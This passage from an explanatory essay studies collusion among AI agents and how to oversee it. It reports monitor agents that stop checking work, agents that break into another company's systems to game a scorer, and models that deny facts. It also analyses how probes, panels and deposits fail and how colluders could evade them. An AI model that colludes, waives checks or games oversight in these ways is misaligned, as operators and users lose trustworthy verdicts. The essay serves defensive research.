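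| Both memories wiped, reward continues | 12% | 79% | 16% |

Pairs that had never received a reward never both accepted, so the reward started the behaviour. Stopping the reward did not reliably end it.

The unexplained penalty produced the result that is hardest for the economic theory to explain. With 10 points deducted, accepting without the log earns 10p − 10, which is never more than zero, while rejecting never earns less than zero. The agents therefore had an incentive to return to the rule, but most kept accepting. However, the test lasted only four episodes, and the agents saw their score fall without being told why. When a message named the violation, GPT-6-Luna changed its behaviour in all 15 histories, but the other two models mostly kept accepting.

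The zeros for a new partner are misleading, because an episode counts only if both agents accept. Once the reward had stopped, the newcomer always rejected, but the remaining agent still accepted in 73% of its verdicts for GPT-6-Luna, 99% for DeepSeek and 56% for Gemini. If the reward continued, the newcomer soon learned to accept too. Within five episodes, both agents had again accepted twice in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna pairs and 13 of 15 Gemini pairs, compared with 2 of 15 and 4 of 15 pairs in which both agents started afresh. All the DeepSeek pairs did so in either case. When the newcomer came from a different model, 69 of 90 pairs still relapsed.

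Partial memory wipes were also unreliable. After the reward stopped, Cahyono deleted the agents' past messages, their private notes or the reasons for their verdicts. GPT-6-Luna stopped accepting when it lost the messages, but the behaviour continued in the other eight combinations of model and deleted material, though sometimes less often. Tirole's advice to keep relationships short therefore seems to require a full reset for AI agents, and even a full reset works only temporarily if the reward stays in place.

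Fixing the cause worked best. Cahyono told the agents that complete logs would now fit, and planted faults in one partner's work. Agents that had been accepting work without logs now read the logs, and accepted only 2 of 135 faulty pieces. Agents with wiped memories accepted none.

These rates may overstate how persistent the behaviour is, since Cahyono studied only pairs that had started accepting within ten episodes. The main experiment also used only one kind of task. In a small trial with database searches, GPT-6-Luna pairs still accepted together in only 1 of 25 episodes after learning that the reward had ended.

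### Is waiving an impossible rule collusion?

The agents could always have obeyed the rule by rejecting, but they could not approve good work without breaking it. Cahyono regards their first acceptances as a reasonable adaptation and thinks the problem is that they continue accepting after the reward has stopped or the partner has changed.

Unlike a cartel member, who gains by breaking the agreement, an agent in this game gains by accepting no matter what its partner does, so it needs no agreement, threat or shared plan. Only 9 of the 45 pairs began with an explicit agreement, such as a Gemini agent's proposal to accept any conclusion that seemed reasonable. In the others, at least one agent relaxed the rule privately. An agent that keeps accepting while its partner always rejects is following its own habit rather than acting as part of a coalition.

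The agents also did little to protect each other. In another test, an auditor asked GPT-6-Luna agents whether the complete log had arrived, and the partner lost 10 points if they truthfully said no. Agents that had been accepting work without logs answered truthfully all 60 times. When partners admitted that their work might be wrong and asked for approval anyway, these agents accepted wrong work in only 2 of 27 cases.

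Still, the people who rely on the verdicts are worse off, because they believe someone has examined each accepted piece of work. If partners are wrong 13% of the time and agents accept everything, 13% of the approvals are false. The experiment is good evidence that AI monitors can stop monitoring and that resetting incentives may not make them start again, but it is weak evidence that they would take a bribe or conspire against their operator.

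Agents facing an impossible task can behave much worse. Luo and colleagues describe the 2026 sandbox incident, in which OpenAI's agents coordinated to break into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. METR, an independent evaluator, found that the agents were trying to make the scoring program pass tasks that had no solution.

### Deposits and rewards for informers

An operator can also try to turn colluders against each other. *Breaking the Secret* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scheme for robots and other agents that share physical tasks. Every agent pays an honesty deposit when it joins and gets it back when it leaves with a clean record. A member of a coalition can report the others anonymously before their plan causes damage, but must put down a reporting deposit of the same size. The operator then observes the accused agents. If they behave as the report predicts,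 the informer gets the reporting deposit back and receives the other members' honesty deposits. Otherwise, it loses the reporting deposit.

Let the coalition have n members, and let D be the deposit. An informer receives (n − 1)D. If colluding would earn it U, reporting is at least as profitable when

D ≥ U/(n − 1).

If each seller would earn £100 from the scheme, the deposit has to be at least £100 for two sellers, £50 for three and £25 for five. Larger coalitions are easier to break because an informer collects more deposits.

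Liu and colleagues simulated ten agents sharing 1,000 tasks. Two to five of the agents could collude by taking tasks from the others or blocking their way. Gemini 3.1 Pro, ChatGPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 made the agents' decisions. Without honesty deposits, the collusion rate was 100% for all three models. With the full scheme and the models' randomness switched off, a deposit of 1,000 points, ten times the pay for one task, brought Gemini's rate to zero. Bringing DeepSeek's rate to zero took 2,000. At higher randomness, it took deposits of 3,000 to 4,000 to bring the rates for all three models near zero.

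Anonymous reporting and rewards for informers also reduced collusion. At a deposit of 1,000, DeepSeek's collusion rate was 63% with anonymous reporting and 85% without it. At a deposit of 500, ChatGPT-5.4's rate rose from 53% to 67% when informers received no reward.

These results don't confirm the formal guarantee, because the deposits were far smaller than it requires. In the worst case, two colluders take all the tasks, and the formula requires a deposit of half the total value of the work. With 1,000 tasks at 100 points each and no costs, that is 50,000 points. This condition is stricter than necessary, since an informer can keep earning from honest work, but the tests are still better evidence of how three models responded to a description of the scheme than of whether the mathematics works.

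The scheme's cryptography hides an informer among all ten agents, but it cannot keep the informer anonymous if only two agents knew of the plan, because the one that stayed silent knows who reported it.

### False accusations

Rewards for reporting may tempt an agent to accuse honest ones. Liu and colleagues argue that a large reporting deposit prevents this, but their formula doesn't support that. Suppose an agent falsely accuses m others, and the operator believes it with probability q. It gains mD if the accusation succeeds and loses D if it fails, so lying pays on average if

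qmD > (1 − q)D, or q > 1/(m + 1).

A larger deposit doesn't change whether a false accusation pays, because the deposit sets both the reward and the penalty. Falsely accusing one agent pays only if the operator is fooled more than half the time, but falsely accusing four pays if the operator is fooled more than one time in five. A reporting deposit that grew with the number of accused agents would help.

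In the simulations, false accusers earned about 6,000 points and honest agents about 7,000. But the operator verified exactly one report in three, the true one. Liu and colleagues stress that with real robots it is hard to distinguish deliberate obstruction from a sensor error or a dropped object. They offer the scheme as an alternative to costly detection, yet it still requires someone who can tell whether a report is true.

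### Leniency for the first to confess

Leniency programmes also turn cartel members against each other, because only the first to confess escapes its fine entirely, and the others get a reduction at most. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) gives the example of the manufacturer MAN, which avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing the European truck cartel.

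Suppose two sellers each expect to gain £200 by continuing to collude. The authority has a one in five chance of discovering them without a confession and would fine each of them £500. Only the first to confess escapes the fine, and if both confess, each has an even chance of being first. The table shows one seller's expected result.

| | Other seller stays silent | Other seller confesses |
|---|---|---|
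| **Stays silent** | £100 | −£500 |
| **Confesses** | £0 | −£250 |

A seller that expects the other to confess should confess too, which can start a race to confess first. But if each trusts the other to stay silent, neither gains by confessing, so leniency alone works only if it destroys that trust. Adding a reward of more than £100 for the first to confess makes confessing the better choice whether or not a seller expects the other to confess.

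Idowu and colleagues suggest giving AI agents similar immunity, with larger benefits for earlier reports. They also describe a rule by Banerjee for pricing agents. Under this rule, a platform guarantees the revenue of the first seller to cut its price if the others punish it with further cuts. If the guarantee is credible, everyone expects the first cut, prices fall at once, and the platform never has to pay.

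They see several obstacles to the transfer. A company can easily copy, modify or restart an agent, so a penalty attached to one version may not affect the next. Agents that deal with each other for a long time may learn to punish informers. Agents could also take turns colluding and reporting to collect rewards. Deposits prevent this because the informer's reward comes from the other members' deposits, so the group as a whole gains nothing. Rewards paid from the operator's own funds don't prevent it.

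Another objection is that an agent may collude without any internal state that corresponds to knowing it, and so could hardly decide to confess. The audit questions in *Sticky Collusion* suggest a partial answer. GPT-6-Luna correctly stated that a log had not arrived, and it didn't need to recognise its conduct as collusion to do so. An operator may learn more by asking about specific facts than by inviting confessions, though some models in the secret-tools experiments denied plain facts when nobody could check the record.

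### What counts as a reward for an AI agent?

Rewards and fines affect an AI agent's behaviour only if its instructions or training make it care about them. Including a reward of £51 for each honest report in the formula therefore assumes that the monitor will act as though it wanted the money.

The deposit experiments show that points described in a prompt can have this effect, but the unexplained penalty in *Sticky Collusion* had little effect. Language models may need to connect a loss with the conduct that caused it, and to give the points more weight than what they have already concluded from experience. In the game's transcripts, Luo and colleagues found that 98 of 100 agents running the model Qwen3.6 wrote a private note relaxing the rule before they first accepted without a log.

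A reward during training works differently, because it changes the model itself. Luo and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.6 on the same kind of game. They did not reward verdicts merely for being right, since that would reproduce the original problem. Even an extra penalty for approving wrong work would have to grow with the agents' skill. If a verdict earns 1 point when right and loses 1 when wrong, and approving wrong work costs a further λ, blind acceptance still pays unless

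λ ≥ (4p − 2)/(1 − p).

This is about 11 if partners are right 87% of the time, and 36 if they are right 95% of the time.

Their method, PROVE, bases the reward on the evidence. An agent that accepts without the complete log loses 1 point even if the work is correct, and one that rejects without it gets 0. Once the log has arrived, a correct verdict earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1. Always rejecting is therefore not the best strategy when checking is possible.

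Before training, both agents accepted without the logs in 65.0% of episodes. Afterwards they did so in 1.0%, with no detectable fall in the quality of their own work. They still received feedback from the game that their rejections were wrong, and they had their full memories. They also followed the rule when paired with an untrained partner that didn't. When complete logs could be sent, the trained agents accepted as readily as before, so they had not simply learned to reject.

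This kind of training requires access to the model and an automatic way to check whether the evidence arrived. A marketplace could use it on its own monitor, but not on the sellers' agents, which belong to other people. It depends on fines, deposits and rewards for those agents, and would have to test whether each model responds to them.

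## Can a monitor tell collusion from honest coordination?

Honest agents can match each other's prices or talk in private just as colluders do, and colluders may write nothing incriminating. Rose and colleagues tested detectors in one simulated environment where agents colluded without being instructed to. The agents mentioned their coordination in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes.

Rose and colleagues count agents as colluding if they communicate, directly or indirectly, and then take actions that harm others. Ideally, the researchers would also require that the agents would not have acted this way without communicating. Checking this means rerunning events with the messages removed, which is rarely possible outside a laboratory, so in practice the researchers accept a correlation between the communication and the harmful actions.

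### Rare offences and false alarms

Suppose 100 of the 10,000 groups of agents in a marketplace collude, and a monitor catches 90 of them. The reliability of its alarms then depends on the false-alarm rate, which is the share of honest groups it flags.

| False-alarm rate | Colluding groups flagged | Honest groups flagged | Share of flagged groups that collude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 99 | 48% |
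| 0.1% | 90 | about 10 | 90% |

In general, if a share π of groups collude, the monitor catches a share r of them, and its false-alarm rate is f, the share of flagged groups that collude is

πr/[πr + (1 − π)f].

If only one group in a thousand colluded, this share would fall to 8% at the higher false-alarm rate and 47% at the lower one.

Researchers often report a different figure, the AUROC. This is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen colluding group a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A detector with a high AUROC can still miss most collusion when its false-alarm rate is kept low. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, reran Rose and colleagues' detectors on a set of unfamiliar tasks. The best method for each model had an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.85, but at a 1% false-alarm rate it caught only 17% to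 23% of collusion. In the marketplace, a detector with that performance would flag about 20 colluding groups and 99 honest ones.

False alarms also accumulate when a monitor checks the same groups repeatedly. If an honest group has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm each day, it has a 63% chance of at least one within 100 days. Rose and colleagues describe a remedy in which each group starts with a score of 1. Every day, the monitor multiplies the score by the probability of that day's evidence under collusion divided by its probability under honest behaviour, and it raises an alarm if the score reaches 100. An honest group's expected score stays at 1, so by Ville's inequality its chance of ever reaching 100 is at most 1%. This protection delays detection. If each day's evidence favours collusion by 1.5 to 1, the alarm takes 12 days. The guarantee also requires the monitor to know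 how honest groups behave.

### Cartel screens

Competition authorities use statistical tests called screens to look for signs of a cartel. Structural screens identify markets where collusion is likely, and the German railways use them, according to *On suspicious tracks* (2023). Behavioural screens flag unusual prices or bids.

Wallimann, Imhof and Huber (2020), in *A Machine Learning Approach for Flagging Incomplete Bid-rigging Cartels*, tested behavioural screens on Swiss road-building contracts. In a rigged tender, the cartel chooses a winner and its other members submit higher bids as cover. One cartel, in the See-Gaster region, generally kept the cover bids at least 2% to 3% above the winner's. Rigged bids tend to lie close together, which is commonly measured by the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the bids as a percentage of their average.

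If four competing firms bid £100,000, £108,000, £115,000 and £125,000, the coefficient of variation of their bids is 9.5%. If the same firms form a cartel and bid £130,000, £134,000, £137,000 and £140,000, it falls to 3.2%. The real averages in the canton of Ticino were similar, at 3.3% while a cartel of all the local road builders was active and 9.5% after it ended.

A single honest bid can hide this pattern. If an outsider bids £110,000 against the cartel, the coefficient rises to 9.1%, which looks like competition. Wallimann and colleagues therefore calculate their screens for every possible subgroup of three or four bids. In this example, the lowest coefficient for any four bids is 3.2%, which exposes the cartel again. A machine-learning program then combines many such measures.

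To test the idea, researchers added simulated honest bids to the rigged Ticino tenders. An older method with two fixed thresholds flagged 85% of the original rigged tenders, 48% with one honest bid added and 15% with five. The subgroup method still flagged 84% with five honest bids added. Real tenders with outsiders were harder, perhaps because cartel members bid more competitively against outsiders. The table shows the results of the best version.

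| Who bid in the rigged tenders | Rigged tenders flagged | Honest tenders wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more cartel firms, plus outsiders | 71% | 35% |
| Six or more cartel firms, plus outsiders | 87% | 19% |
| Cartel firms only | 83% | 17% |

Even the lowest of these false-alarm rates is far too high for a flag to prove guilt. If 100 of 10,000 tenders were rigged, the program would flag 83 of them along with about 1,650 honest ones. But a screen can still help an authority decide where to look. The Swiss competition commission opened its See-Gaster investigation in 2013 mainly because of a statistical analysis. It then established that the firms had met once or twice a month and circulated a table of upcoming contracts, in which each firm marked the contracts it wanted with one star and those it wanted most with two. The commission fined the firms more than 5 million francs in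 total. The analysis had missed two of the eight firms involved.

*Detecting bid-rigging coalitions in different countries and auction formats* (2021) applies screens to groups of firms instead of whole tenders, and correctly classifies at least nine in ten groups in Italy, Japan and Switzerland. But the typical values of the most important screens differ considerably between those countries, so a threshold that works in one market may fail in another.

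### Collusive prices without collusion

Agents that collude tacitly have no explicit agreement for an investigator to find, and prices like theirs can arise without any collusion. *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (Cho and Williams, 2024) shows this with a model of two firms whose software sets prices. A firm that charges p while its rival charges p′ sells 1 − p + 0.7p′ units, and production costs are zero. Competing firms would each charge 0.77, while firms in a cartel would each charge 1.67.

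Each firm's software considers two explanations of its rival's price. Either the rival ignores the firm's own price, or it responds according to p′ = α₀ + α₁p, where the software estimates α₀ and α₁ from past prices. In the second case, the price that maximises the firm's immediate profit is

p = (1 + 0.7α₀)/[2(1 − 0.7α₁)].

If the firm believes its rival always charges 0.77 (α₁ = 0), this gives a price of 0.77. If it believes its rival matches every price exactly (α₀ = 0 and α₁ = 1), this gives 1.67. The software averages the prices from these two explanations, giving more weight to the explanation that has been more profitable, and adds a small random change each period. High prices then arise in four steps.

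1. By chance, the random changes move both prices in the same direction several times.
2. Each firm's estimate of α₁ rises. It now expects its rival to follow a price increase, so it raises its price.
3. Because both firms do this, their prices really do rise together. The estimates approach 1 and the prices approach 1.67.
4. Once prices stop rising, only the unrelated random changes remain and the estimates fall. One firm cuts its price, the other eventually undercuts it, and both return to about 0.77.

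The cycle later repeats. To an outside observer, the firms would look like a cartel with occasional price wars, but they never communicate and know nothing about each other's software. They also give no weight to future profits, so a threat of punishment could not influence them. In simulations where both firms always assumed that the rival responds, they averaged a profit of 0.680 per period, compared with about 0.591 under competition, which gives a collusion index of about 0.36.

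Cho and Williams conclude that parallel price increases cannot prove collusion without further evidence, such as information about how the algorithm works. In their example, an inspector could see from the software that it ignores future profits. Two sellers accused of collusion could cite the model in their defence more convincingly than ten could, because the high-price episodes disappear as the number of firms grows. The episodes also become rarer if the software gives less weight to new observations.

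### A test with honest look-alikes

Messages don't always provide the missing proof. In *Colosseum*, some pairs of agents gained at their teammates' expense while their messages looked innocent, and others plotted in their messages but did not gain. Rose and colleagues therefore examined the models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They used probes, which are small classifiers trained to recognise patterns in activations. In a blackjack game where one agent secretly passed information to a partner through ordinary conversation, their best method for each model had an AUROC of 0.99 or 1.00. Claude Sonnet, given the transcripts and some examples of collusion, caught 11 of 20 cases.

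Mohsin and Rahman noticed that when researchers trained and tested such probes, every colluder had received an instruction to collude and no honest agent had. A probe could therefore succeed by detecting the instruction, whether or not the agent acted on it.

A test for telling collusion from honest coordination used committees of three to eight agents, all running Qwen3-14B. Each committee discussed a case for four rounds and then voted between two options. The evidence supported one option. In 1,000 committees, some members received a secret instruction to steer the vote towards the other option, and if there were several such members, they also had a private channel. Another 1,900 committees were honest, but many of them resembled colluding ones in some way.

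| Honest committees | Number | What they have in common with collusion |
|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 700 | Nothing |
| Honest coordination | 600 | Some members have private instructions and a private channel, which they use to check the evidence |
| Refusal | 300 | Some members receive the instruction to collude, with a note that they have decided to refuse |
| Open preference | 150 | Some members have a stated interest in the colluders' option |
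| Cost pressure | 150 | The chair tells everyone that costs favour the colluders' option |

The next table shows how well several monitors did before the vote, with thresholds that gave a 1% false-alarm rate.

| Monitor | Collusion attempts caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Rose and colleagues' type of probe, retrained | 6% | 0.78 |
| Word counts in public messages | 20% | 0.68 |
| Better of two language-model judges | 25% | 0.67 |
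| Probe trained on agents' own decisions | 45% | 0.91 |
| Probe trained with honest look-alikes | 86% | 0.99 |

The retrained probe had a higher AUROC than the judge but caught a quarter as many attempts. Mohsin and Rahman found that the probe trained with look-alikes mostly detected something other than a decision to collude, although it still caught 70% of attempts at a 0.1% false-alarm rate. In the marketplace, this would mean flagging 70 colluding groups and about 10 honest ones.

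### Three ways to overrate a monitor

A monitor can score well because it is tested after the vote, when the outcome is known. At that point, a simple rule that flags any committee where someone chose the colluders' option had an AUROC of 0.990, and both language-model judges had an AUROC of 0.97. Before the vote, the rule caught nothing and the judges' AUROC was 0.67. These pre-vote scores are the ones that matter for stopping a bad decision.

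A monitor can also react to the instruction to collude rather than to collusion itself. The retrained probe could not distinguish colluders from agents that had refused to collude (AUROC 0.46). Mohsin and Rahman also rebuilt another published detector, AcMAS, which flagged 88% of colluders, 85% of refusers and 76% of honest coordinators, but only 19% of agents without special instructions.

The probe trained with look-alikes separated colluders from refusers perfectly, but the refusers' prompts contained an extra note that they had decided to refuse. When Mohsin and Rahman removed the instruction, the note and the private messages and scored the same public messages again, the AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61. It fell only to 0.75–0.80 in a second, code-review task and in committees running two larger models. The probe also flagged 59% of committees whose would-be colluders had made no private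 deal and had not voted for their option. The removal test is imperfect because the probe was not trained on prompts with those parts removed, but both results suggest that the instruction affected the probe's scores more than the decision did.

Mohsin and Rahman trained a probe to detect the decision itself, using agents that all received the same instruction and could choose whether to follow it. The probe kept an AUROC of 0.73 after they removed the instruction. But at a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught only 45% of attempts, and honest agents that had made private agreements caused its worst false alarms. More training examples did not help. In the marketplace, it would flag 45 colluding groups and 99 honest ones.

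Finally, a probe can look better than a text monitor simply because the public messages contain little evidence. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued publicly for the group's preferred option before the vote. Mohsin and Rahman built a monitor that was given the option every member had supported in each round, and it caught only 5% of attempts. They treat this as an upper bound for monitors that read public text. But word counts caught 20% and a language-model judge caught 25%, so the bound isn't strict, and the wording must contain evidence beyond the positions members take. Text is also more useful against successful attempts, which matter most, because only 19% of them included no public argument for the group's option.

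### How far the probe results carry over

Mohsin and Rahman also trained a collusive goal into some agents' weights, so that no prompt mentioned it. Their look-alike probe ranked these agents above honest ones almost perfectly (AUROC of about 0.99). But at the threshold from the earlier test, it also flagged 21% to 28% of the honest groups. When they moved the probe between the committee and code-review tasks, a nominal 1% false-alarm rate rose to 2.5% in one direction and 4.0% in the other. At 4.0%, the marketplace would wrongly flag 396 groups. As with cartel screens, an operator has to reset the threshold for each new setting, but needs only examples of honest behaviour to do so.

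Probes are less reliable at detecting collusion that agents develop by themselves. In the game by Shi, Zhang and Yang where agents waive each other's checks, the same probe did no better than chance, while word counts detected the collusion with an AUROC of 0.89 because the agents discussed the arrangement openly. Rose and colleagues likewise found that probes trained on instructed collusion worked only partly on collusion that emerged without instructions. Neither text nor activations are reliably better, so an operator that can read both should use both.

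A probe that detects instructions could still warn an operator that someone has hacked an agent or planted a secret instruction in its input. The probe does not show whether the agent acted on that instruction, and it works only with access to the model's internals, which a marketplace would usually lack for its sellers' agents.

### What each victim needs to prove

Buyers need to know whether they are paying too much. Prices and reliable cost data can show this, whether the cause is a secret agreement, tacit collusion or the feedback in Cho and Williams's model. In Britain, punishing the sellers usually also requires proof of an agreement or concerted practice. That proof could come from messages, from inside knowledge of the software or from an informer, who might be attracted by a reward.

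A rival that loses sales to a coalition's low price has a harder time proving collusion, because honest competition has the same effect. The rival needs evidence that the coalition planned to drive it out, such as messages, or financial records showing that the coalition accepted losses that would pay off only if the rival left. In a team with a shared task, the operator can use regret measures like those in *Colosseum*, which show losses but not whether anyone intended them.

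People who rely on a monitor need a warning before they act on a false report. Suspicious messages or activations can be enough to justify a warning, because the response can be as mild as asking someone independent to recheck the work.

How much proof is necessary depends on what the response would cost if the suspicion were wrong. Let B be the benefit of acting against a colluding group and C the cost of acting against an honest one. Acting is worthwhile on average if the probability of collusion is above

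C/(B + C).

Suppose stopping a colluding group is worth £50 to the marketplace's users. If expelling an honest group would cost £950, the marketplace should be at least 95% sure that a group is colluding before expelling it. If a rule change would stop the collusion just as well and cost an honest group only £10, the marketplace needs to be only about 17% sure. An alarm that is right 48% of the time would justify changing the rules but not expelling the group.

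Changing the rules can also help when nobody is guilty. In Cho and Williams's model, prices stay near 0.77 if both firms' software must assume that the rival ignores its price. Swiss public agencies sometimes invite only three to five firms to bid, and an agency that sees suspiciously similar bids could open the next tender to everyone without accusing anybody. Closing private channels between agents would be more disruptive, because honest teams use them to divide their work.

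## What mix of agents keeps oversight reliable?

If sellers might bribe or persuade a marketplace's monitor, the marketplace can divide the monitoring among many agents. Colluding sellers then have to bribe or persuade several monitors, or get enough of their own members chosen as monitors. How many monitors have to be honest depends on the rule that turns their reports into a decision.

| Oversight rule | Honest share needed | Reason |
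|---|---|---|
| All honest agents must reach the same decision, using messages that nobody can authenticate | More than two thirds | A liar can tell different agents different things |
| A majority of a panel decides | More than half of the panel | Colluders can vote together |
| The longest public record counts, and agents earn rewards for extending it | Between two thirds and nearly all | Colluders can hold back their work and make other agents' work worthless |
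| Honest agents report colluders, who then pay a penalty | Depends on the penalty | Fewer honest agents make fewer reports |

### Agents that can lie to each other

Suppose a lead monitor, L, tells two others, A and B, either to suspend a seller or to leave it alone. A and B then compare what they heard. L told A to suspend the seller, but B says that L told B to leave the seller alone. A can't tell whether L or B is lying. If B made up its order, L is honest and A should suspend the seller. If L gave two different orders, A has heard the same things, so it has to suspend the seller in that case too. By the same reasoning, B has to follow whatever L told it. So when L is the liar, A suspends the seller and B doesn't.

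*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) uses this argument to show that three agents cannot cope with one liar, then extends the result to larger groups. If some method let 3m agents cope with m liars, three agents could use it to cope with one liar by each simulating a third of the group, which would contradict the first result. A group therefore needs at least 3m + 1 members to cope with m liars. Ten agents can cope with three liars, as in the charger market, but not with four.

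Adding a fourth agent, C, solves the original problem. L sends its order to A, B and C. Each passes what it heard to the other two, then follows the majority of its three reports. If C lies, A and B each have two true reports and one false one. If L lies, all three receive the same three reports and make the same decision.

The two-thirds limit disappears if agents can sign their messages in a way nobody can forge. B can no longer invent an order, and if L gives two different orders, A and B can prove it. AI agents can use digital signatures, so this limit may matter less to them than to the generals in the original puzzle. But a signature shows only who sent a message, so the honest agents will agree on what everybody reported but can still be wrong if most of the reports are false.

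The guarantee also holds only for agents that follow the method exactly, and language models that discuss a decision freely may not agree even when all of them are honest. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of 4 to 16 agents to settle on one of the numbers they had started with, and no agent had a preference for any number. When all the agents were honest, only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. The larger of two Qwen3 models succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller in 15.8%. Warning the agents that some of them might be dishonest lowered the larger model's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, even though all of them were honest.

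When the researchers added one to four dishonest agents to a group of eight honest ones, agreement became even rarer. Most of the failed runs ran out of time, and the groups rarely settled on an invalid result. This is only weak evidence that a coalition couldn't steer such a group, because the prompt told the dishonest agents to prevent agreement and gave them no result to promote. They also had to send everyone the same message, so they could not send different agents conflicting messages, the tactic behind the two-thirds limit. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) proposes that each agent judge for itself how reliable incoming answers are and filter out the weak ones, since a dishonest sender can lie about its confidence.

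### Votes by a random panel

Many oversight schemes don't need every agent to agree. They need a majority of a small panel to reach the right verdict. If a share x of a large population colludes, a random panel of five has a colluding majority with probability

10x³(1 − x)² + 5x⁴(1 − x) + x⁵.

At x = 0.2 this comes to 0.0512 + 0.0064 + 0.0003, or about 5.8%. The table gives the same probability for other panels.

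| Colluders' share of the population | One monitor | Panel of 5 | Panel of 11 | Panel of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 5.8% | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| 40% | 40% | 31.7% | 24.7% | 17.4% |
| 60% | 60% | 68.3% | 75.3% | 82.6% |

Larger panels help when most of the population is honest, but they help much less as the share of colluders approaches half, and they do harm once colluders are the majority. In a small population, the exact numbers matter. If the marketplace drew five of the ten charger sellers to judge a complaint, all three colluders would have to be on the panel to control it, which would happen 8.3% of the time.

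These figures hold only if panels are drawn at random and cannot be redrawn. Suppose 100 agents, 20 of them colluders, sit on 20 panels of five. If the colluders could choose their seats, they could place three members on each of six panels and control 30% of the verdicts. If they could instead ask for a new panel after each verdict they disliked, they would have about an even chance of getting a panel they controlled within 12 attempts.

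Honest panellists also make mistakes. If each of them is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, and colluders always vote the wrong way, a panel of five drawn from a population with 20% colluders reaches the wrong verdict 13.8% of the time. That is more than twice the 5.8% due to colluding majorities alone.

### Monitors that make the same mistakes

That calculation depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If a misleading report has a 10% chance of fooling each honest monitor on a panel, and their mistakes are independent, it fools a majority of five monitors 0.9% of the time and a majority of eleven 0.03% of the time. If the monitors are all copies of one model and fail together, the report fools the whole panel 10% of the time, regardless of the panel's size.

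Two monitors are independent if knowing that one has made a mistake says nothing about whether the other has. Two monitors that are each wrong 10% of the time would then both be wrong 1% of the time. If their mistakes have a correlation of φ, they are both wrong with probability

p² + φp(1 − p),

where p is the error rate of each. With φ at 0.39, this is about 4.5%.

That value of φ comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. To find how many independent votes such a panel is worth, Kohli used a standard formula from survey statistics. For k judges with an average correlation of φ,

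effective votes = k/(1 + (k − 1)φ).

Because their errors were correlated, the panel's nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation, φ, could never raise that number above 1/φ, or about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of the items and its best single member on 71.8%, whereas independent judges with the same error patterns would have reached about 94%. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

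Choosing models from different companies helped little. The average correlation was about 0.44 for pairs from the same family and 0.39 for pairs from different families, and the highest was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their mistakes more alike. Kohli estimated that human judges provided four to six effective votes, but did so by drawing labels at random from everyone's pooled answers, which removes any tendency of particular people to err together.

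Mixing models is better than using copies of one model. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten honest forecasting agents running the same model were worth only about 1.4 independent ones. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a software experiment by Ron and colleagues in which combining models made failures less correlated, but improved reliability by less than half as much as independent failures would have.

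Models' mistakes may become more alike as the models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had made them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend, and also found that AI judges give higher scores to models that resemble them, even after controlling for those models' accuracy. A monitor may therefore be most lenient towards the agents whose mistakes it shares.

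Later tests on newer models gave similar results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. The average correlation between pairs of models can also understate how often all of them fail at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that 15 leading models all gave wrong answers to the same 16 of 480 questions, or 3.3%, while a standard calculation from the average correlation predicted 0.11%. The gap remained when the researchers kept only one model per company.

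*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from three companies. It lists overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and similar designs among the likely causes. So the fact that models come from different companies is poor evidence that they err independently. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) recommends measuring how the models behave and checking that the measure predicts the failures that matter.

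Nearly all of this evidence concerns honest mistakes on questions with known answers, made when nobody was trying to fool the panel. A coalition could search for a story that fools one model and then try it on the others, so joint failures might be more common than the correlations imply. Independence also depends on what the monitors see. Two very different models that read the same incomplete record will both miss whatever it leaves out. A monitor that checks prices and another that reads messages may catch different things even if they run the same model.

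### When an honest majority gets less than its share

In systems that rely on rewards to keep their members honest, even a large honest majority may not be enough. The best-known example is Bitcoin, a digital currency whose users keep a public record of every payment. Computers called miners compete to solve puzzles, and the miner that solves one adds a block of payments to the record and earns a reward. If two versions of the record exist, miners are supposed to build on the longer one, and blocks that end up outside that version earn nothing.

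In *Majority is not Enough*, Eyal and Sirer (2013) showed how a minority of colluding miners can hide its blocks to earn a larger share of the rewards than its share of the computing power. Many people had assumed that such a group could earn only a proportional share.

1. The coalition finds a block, keeps it secret and starts working on the next one. Honest miners carry on from the old end of the record.
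2. If the coalition finds a second block before the honest miners find their first, it has a lead of two. It publishes its secret blocks just before the honest miners catch up. Its version is longer, so everyone adopts it and the honest miners' blocks are worthless.
3. If the honest miners find a block while the coalition has only one, the coalition publishes its block at once. There are now two versions of equal length, and some honest miners build on each.

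Both sides waste work, but the honest miners waste proportionally more. Bitcoin adjusts its puzzle difficulty to keep new blocks coming at a steady rate, so miners who gain a larger share of the surviving blocks earn more.

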